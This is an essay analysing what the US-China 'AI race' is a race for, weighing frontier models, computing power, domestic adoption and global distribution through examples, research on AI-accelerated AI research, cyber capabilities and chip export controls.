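# What the AI race is for: the frontier, computing power or widespread adoption

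## What an AI race could be a race for

The "AI race" usually means the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race," and American politicians and lobbyists often cite the race when they argue for lighter regulation of AI companies. They seldom explain what the winner would gain. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote the plan's prediction that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards, but "largest" could refer to models, data centers or users. David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar," gave a more exact test, which the security analysts Kahl and Mitre quote in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that’s winning." A country could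 pass that test with the second-best model. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks people who want to reach powerful AI a year or two before China what would happen after they succeeded.

### The candidate prizes

An AI race could be a race to build the most capable model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. A country's *frontier lead* is the time a follower needs to match its best model, usually given in months. Talking with Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl 2025), the political scientist Colin Kahl describes this as a race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning models as smart as the smartest humans across a wide range of mental work. The goal matters because it could bring *recursive self-improvement*,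 in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and so speed up progress, and a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how, after the release of ChatGPT, officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would let whoever got there first dominate for good.

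Another answer is the *compute stock*, the total AI computing power a country or company can use. Developers need it for training models, running experiments and *inference*, which is running a trained model to do work. The stock includes computing power that a country neither made nor houses, such as American chips that a Chinese company rents in a Southeast Asian data center.

The remaining answer is that the race is for the widest use of AI. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its makers to users across the economy, the state and other countries. It is central to this debate because many people expect AI to be a *general-purpose technology*. Such a technology, like electricity, keeps improving, finds a use in most sectors and pays off only when firms also change such things as their machinery, training and ways of working. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a theory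 of national power on this kind of spread.

Diffusion at home and diffusion abroad are different goals, however. *Domestic adoption* is the use of AI by a country's own firms, public bodies, armed forces and people, and it mostly brings more and better output. *Global distribution* is the use of a country's chips, cloud services and models in other countries, and it brings revenue and influence. People who work on the subject mix the two up in speech. Chivvis used "AI diffusion" for AI in other countries, and when Kahl later said that he wanted the technology "widely diffused," Chivvis had to ask whether he meant inside the United States. A country can also distribute *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, all over the world without selling anything, but it cannot take them back.

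### Two invented countries

Suppose two countries, Arlia and Brevia, have equally large economies and the same kinds of firms. Arlia's best model can do 90 of every 100 tasks that a firm might hand to a machine. Brevia's best model is eight months behind and can do 80. But only one firm in ten uses AI seriously in Arlia, compared with four in ten in Brevia. If each of those firms hands over everything its model can do, AI does 9 percent of all such tasks in Arlia (0.9 × 0.1) and 32 percent in Brevia (0.8 × 0.4). Better research will not close that gap, since even a perfect model would raise Arlia's share only to 10 percent.

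Suppose one of the tasks that only Arlia's model can do is breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The averages then stop mattering, because for eight months Arlia has a weapon that Brevia lacks, and what it does in those months may count for more than years of Brevian office work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, gives a real example. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and chain them together on its own. The paper argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it.

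Computing power also limits AI's share of the work in a country. If Brevia has only enough chips to serve one firm in ten, that share falls from 32 percent to 8 percent, just below Arlia's, however keen Brevia's firms are to use AI. If twenty other countries run their hospitals and tax offices on Brevia's models, Brevia earns money and gains some leverage over those governments, but AI's share of the work inside Brevia doesn't change.

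Which of the two is winning depends on whether national power comes mainly from rare capabilities or from the total amount of useful work, and on what a country can do with eight months. We could not settle this by measuring more carefully.

### What depends on the prize

A race for the best model could have a finish line only if recursive self-improvement let the leader advance too fast for anyone to catch up, which is a strong assumption. Arbel and Tokson accept this as one potential case for a durable lead, then give reasons to doubt it. Returns to research usually diminish. Model performance has tended to rise with the logarithm of the inputs, so each equal improvement requires several times the inputs of the last. The supply of chips, factories and electricity would also limit a system that was good at improving itself, and China builds power plants much faster than the United States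 does. Without runaway improvement, they argue, the only lasting victory would be to use a temporary lead to cripple the rival for good, by conquest, by destroying its ability to do AI research or by a credible threat of annihilation. This seems right as far as it goes, but the doubt about self-improvement relies on the record of earlier technologies, none of which could do its own research.

Neither computing power nor adoption has an obvious threshold of this sort. Chips age, and a country that stops buying new ones loses its lead within a few years. Adoption is never quite complete, because firms have to learn again when the technology changes. Kahl therefore calls competition "more verb than outcome." The technology writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, would rather speak of winning "the AI future" than of winning the race. For Wang, that future includes getting companies and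 workers to use the technology.

Second place in an AI race is worth nothing if the first country to reach powerful AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. It is worth a good deal if the runner-up is a *fast follower*, a competitor that lets others reach a capability first and then reproduces it quickly and cheaply. One way to do this is *distillation*, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. But the Soviet Union's second place was valuable partly because the United States did not use those years to stop the Soviet program, and another leader might.

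A country loses least by coming second in domestic adoption. If a Brevian factory doubles its output, Arlia's output does not halve, although Arlia may lose export markets and will be concerned if the factory makes missiles. The loss from coming second in global distribution is somewhere in between. A government that has built its services on one country's chips and cloud may find it expensive to switch. But Arbel and Tokson see few of the network effects that would let the first seller of AI keep a market, and a customer can buy from both sides.

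Which policies help also depends on what the race is for, and calls to win it have been used to support opposite policies. Someone who wants the largest stock of computing power will try to keep advanced chips from rivals and may be wary of selling them widely, while someone who wants global distribution will sell them. In May 2025 Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to *The Real AI Race*, Kahl and Mitre's longer essay in Foreign Affairs. For someone who cares most about domestic adoption, neither restricting nor selling chips is the main concern. Kahl and Mitre's proposals for domestic adoption include tax credits for industrial robots and retraining for displaced workers.

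A dispute over one American export rule shows the conflict. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion." "Diffusion" here means the movement of chips and models across borders, which the rule set out to control, rather than widespread adoption. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes new controls on the parameters of certain advanced closed models and country-by-country allocations of computing power. Four months later, under President Trump, BIS told companies in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule. The complaint was partly about distribution, because the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status."

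The rule nevertheless stayed legally in effect, as Congress's audit office, the GAO, noted a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). A new regulation formally removed most of it only on November 19, 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The new regulation also requires licenses for chips bound for data centers that provide significant remote computing power to companies headquartered in China. So the "Diffusion Rule" was not a program to get more people to use AI.

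### Two published lists of races

In July 2025 Kahl and Mitre divided the AI competition into five races. Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden and now teaches at Stanford.

- **Innovation.** This is the race to AGI. They saw an American lead, but a fragile one, with China's top models only months behind.
- **National security integration.** The goal is to turn AI into military and intelligence advantage. American agencies lacked early access to the newest models and bought technology slowly, while the Chinese state could direct commercial technology into its armed forces.
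- **Economic integration.** This race runs through factories, logistics, health care and finance. They judged that the United States excelled in software and had fallen behind in physical industries. Kahl later put China's installations of industrial robots in 2024 at 300,000, against something like 35,000 in the United States.
- **The global tech stack.** A "stack" is the set of layers an AI service runs on, from chips and data centers up to models. American companies invest where customers are rich, and Kahl and Mitre feared that subsidized, "good enough" Chinese systems would fill the gap in poorer countries.
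- **The race to the bottom.** Both countries should avoid this one. In their hurry they may cut corners on safety, and so make misuse, accidental military escalation or loss of control over an AI system more likely.

Anthropic's paper of May 2026 names four fronts in the AI race: intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience, meaning political stability through the economic upheaval AI may bring. It describes the race as an ongoing contest for advantage rather than one with a finish line.

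| Prize | Kahl and Mitre | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable model | Innovation | Intelligence |
| Compute stock | No separate race; part of innovation and of the global tech stack | No separate front; an input to all of them |
| Domestic adoption | National security integration and economic integration | Domestic adoption |
| Global distribution | Global tech stack | Global distribution |
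| Outside these prizes | Race to the bottom | Resilience |

Neither list has a separate entry for computing power, but that does not mean it is considered minor, since Anthropic also calls the competition "in large part a race for compute." Both accounts present it as a means, but every other prize requires it, so one can reasonably ask whether it is the thing to fight over.

Anthropic also ranks its fronts more plainly than Kahl and Mitre do. Intelligence comes first, because the company expects the most capable models to bring the largest geopolitical changes and also to drive adoption and sales abroad. But it concedes that intelligence is not enough, since China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster, which is the purpose of Beijing's AI Plus plan, and by selling them cheaply to the world. The company sells frontier models and competes with the Chinese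 laboratories it wants governments to restrict, so its ranking deserves some caution. Its denial that the race has a finish line is also weaker than it sounds, because the paper urges policymakers to "lock in" a lead while they can, and its two scenarios for 2028 depend on whether they do.

Kahl later moved further from the idea of a single winner. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), published in Foreign Affairs in January, divides the competition into advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the world's technologies and standards, and the integration of AI into physical systems such as robots and vehicles. Computing power gets its own category this time, and Kahl regards it as the largest American advantage, with US firms controlling roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 percent. Kahl argues that an edge in one area does not automatically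 carry over to the others, and that the most plausible outcome is therefore an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American firms lead in the most advanced AI services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology abroad and build AI into machines and factories. Kahl thought this split became more likely when Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers.

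Kahl and Anthropic disagree about whether a country that leads at the frontier will also lead in the other races. If users tend to choose the best model, it can expect to win most of the others too. If buyers settle for a cheaper model that does the job, it has to win each race separately. Kahl's evidence for the second view is that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was already marginal in January 2026 for drafting text, translation, routine code and customer service. This is good evidence about those tasks but weak evidence about work that only the newest models can do, such as finding and chaining unknown software flaws. Anthropic puts intelligence first because of that kind of work.

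## The case for racing to the most capable model

The best-known case for racing to the most capable model is "Situational Awareness," an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems about a year later, because AGI would speed up AI research. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* compares the likely military effect of a lead in superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because AI systems would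 get through decades of military research and could learn to locate hidden submarines. If AI improved itself quickly enough, "a lead of mere months could be decisive."

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic also puts intelligence first but is more cautious, asking for policies that might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its reasons are much the same: AI that does AI research could make a lead grow, some capabilities matter as soon as a single user has them, and the best model tends to win the most customers. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

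### AI that builds better AI

The self-improvement argument has several steps, and it fails if any of them is wrong. AI takes over a growing share of AI research, which speeds up the research. Faster research yields better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips, and the more capable model then does still more of the research. The laboratory with the best model gets the largest boost, so its lead grows. Eventually its government can turn that lead into military or economic power.

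AI already does a large share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 above 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

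But researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, a skill they call research taste. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course, showed Claude only the earlier work and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the model's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' choices only about 20 percent of the time. So Claude can often spot a mistake, but these figures don't show that it chooses better overall.

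Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran a more direct test. They gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Participants could only propose experiments and read the results. The same AI coder ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill did not count, and each attempt had at most 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The main score is the computing time the best human attempt takes to reach a result, divided by the time the model takes to reach the same result. A model that takes 10 hours where the best human attempt takes 20 would have a multiplier of 2.

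Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about one-thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. This is good evidence that AI can now direct a well-defined program of experiments at least as efficiently as a strong researcher. It is weaker evidence of runaway progress, because the quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing they took, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found that none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, which suggests that the tasks seldom required one. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, since real research rarely comes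 with one, the multipliers of the two models tested fell by about half.

TasteVal does not cover the choice of research problem, and AI looks worse at that. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish, and the agents matched those papers' ideas at only 18 percent of the human level. This measures agreement with a research community, which may be wrong about what is worth doing. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, avoided this limitation by having a separate AI attempt all 415 experiments that a group of agents had proposed. The agents' top choices did better than a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the experiments the agents had written down first.

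### Whether the loop is strong enough

The best reply to the self-improvement argument is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers' work can replace computing power. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When they counted raw computing power, the estimate was 2.58, which suggests that researchers could make up for a shortage of it. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was about zero, which suggests that researchers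 could not make up for a shortage of such experiments. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive. The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

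Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the whole loop into one condition. Progress accelerates by itself, with no additional people or chips, if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort, e is the percentage gain in research effort from 1 percent more capability, and c is the percentage gain in capability from 1 percent more efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. With invented values of 1.5 for r, 2 for e and 0.3 for c, the product of the three is 0.9, and progress slows down unless the company keeps adding people and chips. If e rises to 2.5, the product is 1.125, and progress speeds up even if the company adds neither. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower e, because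 a smarter model would then add less to research.

Using data available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loop of AI speeding up AI research would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of general ability, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9 percent and rising, not counting improvements in research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their own results, the loop became self-sustaining under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, the loop needs more favorable assumptions, and it fails once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget.

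Evidence from inside a laboratory is harder to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest earlier rate. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, concludes from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already passed this threshold.

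Others explain the same acceleration differently. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Counting those chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to help much, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Both companies may simply have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, or training by reward, at different times.

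The reply about experiments is partly right. AI does speed up AI research, and better-chosen experiments get more out of each chip. In 2025 Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that companies would not let AI systems doing research use billions of dollars' worth of scarce computing power. His argument is harder to believe now that a model can waste less of that power than an expert. But nobody has shown that AI can keep speeding up its own development without more chips, and Anthropic doesn't rely on that. In its May paper, Anthropic describes the discovery of better algorithms as "a compute-intensive process" and expects an advantage in computing power to become an advantage in algorithms.

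### From a faster laboratory to a stronger country

A strong loop could make a frontier lead of a few months decisive without making it any longer. Suppose that Brevia follows exactly the same path as Arlia, eight months later. When Arlia's research speeds up, Brevia's does the same eight months afterward, so the lead is still eight months. But more progress now happens in those months. If the pace has quadrupled, Brevia is as far behind in ability as a 32-month lag would have put it before.

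Arlia's lead will grow in months as well only if it has something that Brevia can't reproduce on the same schedule, such as more chips or well-kept secrets. Aschenbrenner had little faith in secrecy and expected China to steal the key algorithms, or a finished automated AI researcher, and start its own intelligence explosion. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts that self-improving AI could leave some countries behind for good, but means middle powers such as India, Japan and the members of the European Union. That claim is much easier to defend than the same claim about China, which already has capable laboratories.

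The leader must then turn its lead into power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI could improve rapidly at tasks that can be checked quickly and automatically, such as speeding up training code, and much more slowly at designing a missile or running a factory. A decisive strategic advantage of the kind Aschenbrenner described would require both broad capabilities and the factories to build what the AI scientists invent.

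The leader may also not want to run the loop at full speed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because they are still unsure how to make AI systems do what people intend. Aschenbrenner treated this problem as another reason to lead. He argued that a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, can stop for six months to make its systems safe without losing its lead. This is a serious argument for a long lead, but stopping would still use up six months of the advantage the country raced for.

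### Capabilities that need only one user

A single user, such as an intelligence agency, could break into a power grid with Arlia's model even if nobody else adopted it. This argument for racing does not depend on recursive self-improvement, and Claude Mythos Preview is now a real case that supports it.

Through Project Glasswing, announced on April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to a few major technology companies so that they could repair their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this approach "differential access." According to Anthropic's May paper, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, almost 20 times their monthly average for that year. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on simulated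 multi-step attacks.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, assesses the two skills separately. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

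It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. The Firefox figures also reflect how hard people looked, as well as how good the model was. In curl, a code library that people had already searched with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain was less in finding flaws than in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are dangerous.

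Defenders gain from this too. The economics writer Noah Smith raises the possibility on Noahpinion that hacking could become less important if defenders find and fix every flaw before attackers find it. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that many systems at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, turned out to be fairly well protected already.

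This reply is a good answer to the idea that such a model is inherently a weapon, but a weaker answer to the claim that it matters who has the model first. Firefox's users became safer because Anthropic chose to give defenders a head start. An owner with different aims could have kept the model secret and used it to attack. Ding considers Anthropic's warning that Beijing would have had first access to a Chinese Mythos partly valid, since Chinese rules require some companies to report software flaws to the state, though it is unclear which companies they cover. Defenders also have to install patches, and until they do, the next capable model can find the same flaws. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks, and Anthropic wrote in June that patching them had become the bottleneck.

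The head start is short, however. About four months after Mythos Preview came out, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly above the 83.8 percent of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was still well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, with 54.4 percent against 78 percent. A few months may be enough to steal secrets or plant software in a rival's power grid, but that falls far short of the hacking Aschenbrenner imagined, which could shut down a rival's armed forces. A few months may also be enough to repair the most important systems. Mythos Preview is good evidence that thresholds exist, but it provides little evidence about whether crossing one could settle a contest between two large countries.

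### The best model and the most customers

Anthropic's remaining argument is commercial. Customers pay for the model that finishes more of the work, and the company spends the revenue on chips to train a better model. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their analysis and think it is clearly already operating within individual AI companies. If the loop is strong enough, a country that races for the best model also gets adoption.

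As Smith notes, American companies have both better models and far more revenue. Anthropic's May paper adds that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier ones. This evidence fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because American companies also have more computing power to serve customers and a very large, rich home market.

Even so, no model gives its maker lasting control over customers. The American search company Perplexity lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Ding cites this as evidence that the two countries' technologies do not form separate blocs. Customers who can choose models from a menu will stay with one only until a better or cheaper one appears. Anthropic concedes this in its warning about cheap Chinese models.

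The strongest model may not be for sale, either. Mythos finished training in January 2026, according to Smith, and Anthropic's staff had it in February, but outside partners did not get it until April because of the security risk. While a developer holds back its best model, customers can choose only among weaker ones. The commercial argument is therefore weakest for the dangerous capabilities that make the frontier matter most to governments. It is stronger for ordinary work. A lead earns money for as long as it lasts, and that money helps pay for the next model, but the company has to win its customers again with each release.

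## The case that computing power is the prize

A company that wins more customers needs more chips to serve them, and it needs the same chips to develop its next model. Some analysts therefore measure the race by chips instead of models. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power and think democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead. Anthropic takes a similar view in a May 2026 paper, writing that talent, data and better algorithms all matter, but that each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient."

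A country's computing power limits both its progress at the frontier and its adoption of AI. With too few chips, it can't run the experiments that lead to better models or run the models it already has for many users. Chips are also harder to copy than models, whose parameters a spy can carry off on a disk. And a government that doesn't know whether the frontier or adoption will matter more can still be fairly sure that it wants chips, because the same data center can train a model one month and run models for hospitals or hackers the next.

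Those uses compete for the same computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide theirs. In its invented example of such a disclosure, 64 percent goes to research that makes models more capable, including experiments, data preparation and training, and 19 percent goes to serving customers. Most of the rest goes to safeguards and other research, or sits idle.

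### Dividing the chips

Suppose Arlia has 11 million AI chips and Brevia has 1 million, but Brevia's engineers get as much out of one chip as Arlia's get out of two. An AI worker, meaning a copy of a model that works full time, might then need one chip in Arlia and half a chip in Brevia. If neither country used any chips for development, Arlia could run 11 million AI workers and Brevia 2 million. Brevia's efficiency would have cut Arlia's advantage from a factor of 11 to a factor of 5.5.

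But each country has to develop a model before it can run one, and development takes the same computing power however many people use the model. Suppose Arlia needs 1.6 million chips to stay at the frontier. That leaves it 9.4 million, enough for 9.4 million workers. Brevia needs only 800,000 chips for the same research, but that leaves it 200,000, enough for 400,000 workers. Arlia has 11 times as many chips as Brevia in total, but now has enough left for 23.5 times as many workers.

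| Chips Arlia needs for development | Arlia's AI workers | Brevia's AI workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 million | 2 million | 5.5 to 1 |
| 600,000 | 10.4 million | 1.4 million | 7.4 to 1 |
| 1.6 million | 9.4 million | 400,000 | 23.5 to 1 |
| 1.6 million, but Brevia copies at a tenth of the cost | 9.4 million | 1.84 million | 5.1 to 1 |

Brevia does much better if it gives up the frontier, as the last row shows. A shortage of chips is thus a reason to become a fast follower and use the available chips in the economy, which is roughly what Kahl expects Chinese companies to do. Brevia may also lose its efficiency advantage. If its engineers publish their methods and Arlia adopts them, Arlia's chips become twice as productive too.

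### How large the real gap is

Kahl's estimate from January 2026 implies that American firms have seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms. Anthropic cites two other estimates in its May paper. An analysis of product plans from Nvidia and Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, projects that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimates that if the United States tightens its restrictions, it will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

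These figures measure different things. Kahl's counts the chips that companies control, whoever made them. The Huawei figure compares one year's output from one company in each country. It leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would widen the gap, as well as other Chinese chipmakers' output and the American chips that Chinese companies use, which would narrow it. Huawei's falling share doesn't mean its output is falling. If Nvidia doubles its production and Huawei's stays the same, Huawei's share halves. The 11-to-1 figure depends on a policy that Anthropic was asking for, so it is a forecast of what tighter controls could achieve.

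More recent data show how quickly American spending on computing is growing. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Dollars are an imperfect measure of chips, but a Chinese company would need very rapid growth just to keep the gap from widening.

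### Export controls and how companies get around them

A country can also widen its lead in computing power by denying chips to its rival. Barnett (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists this among the main reasons for governments to control computing power. BIS, the US export-control bureau, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and American and allied rules also limit sales of the equipment for making them. Chinese factories have no access to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Anthropic adds that they cannot yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The controls work slowly because they leave China the chips it already has and only limit how many it can add while the American stock keeps growing.

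Smuggling is one way around the controls. Federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server company Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic also cites government and media reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips that the United States bans from sale to China.

A Chinese company can also rent the chips abroad. The Financial Times reported, in an article that Anthropic cites, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. They could do this because American law covered the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

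The Commerce Department then issued the interim rule of November 2026 on its own. BIS presented the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The rule still regulates chips rather than the rental itself. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data center takes on such customers later. Data centers that already serve them have 90 days to get a license. The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips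 going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because BIS sees a risk that chips sent there will end up in China, but it excludes many American-owned buyers.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their top speed, that many would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a common legal marker for a frontier training run, while 30,000 would take about a hundred days. So the rule, if BIS can enforce it, should stop Chinese companies from renting enough chips in one place to train a frontier model.

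The threshold looks less effective against other uses, because it applies only to a single data center or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips in each of fifty unconnected data centers would apparently stay below it everywhere. Training one large model across them would be very difficult, but serving customers or running thousands of small experiments would not. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may still change this.

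### If algorithms matter more than training runs

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI capability had historically come from using more computing power. Seven months later Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the claim is only about "most" of the models.

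Both statements can be true, because the May paper described more than a decade and Kaplan described the last few years. But the May paper used the longer record to argue about the years up to 2028, for which the recent trend is the better guide.

Some of Kaplan's data show progress that larger initial training runs can't explain. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that three successive Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and early 2025 were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training. But their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 140.5 because of what Anthropic did to the models after that training. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

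If so, a large gap in training compute gives a fairly short lead. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that pace, Brevia could match Arlia's best model about 16 months later with one-eleventh of the training compute, provided it learned the new methods as soon as Arlia did. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and finds that the requirement fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, the delay would be seven to ten months. The MIRI figure is probably closer to what a fast follower experiences, although distillation may account for some of it.

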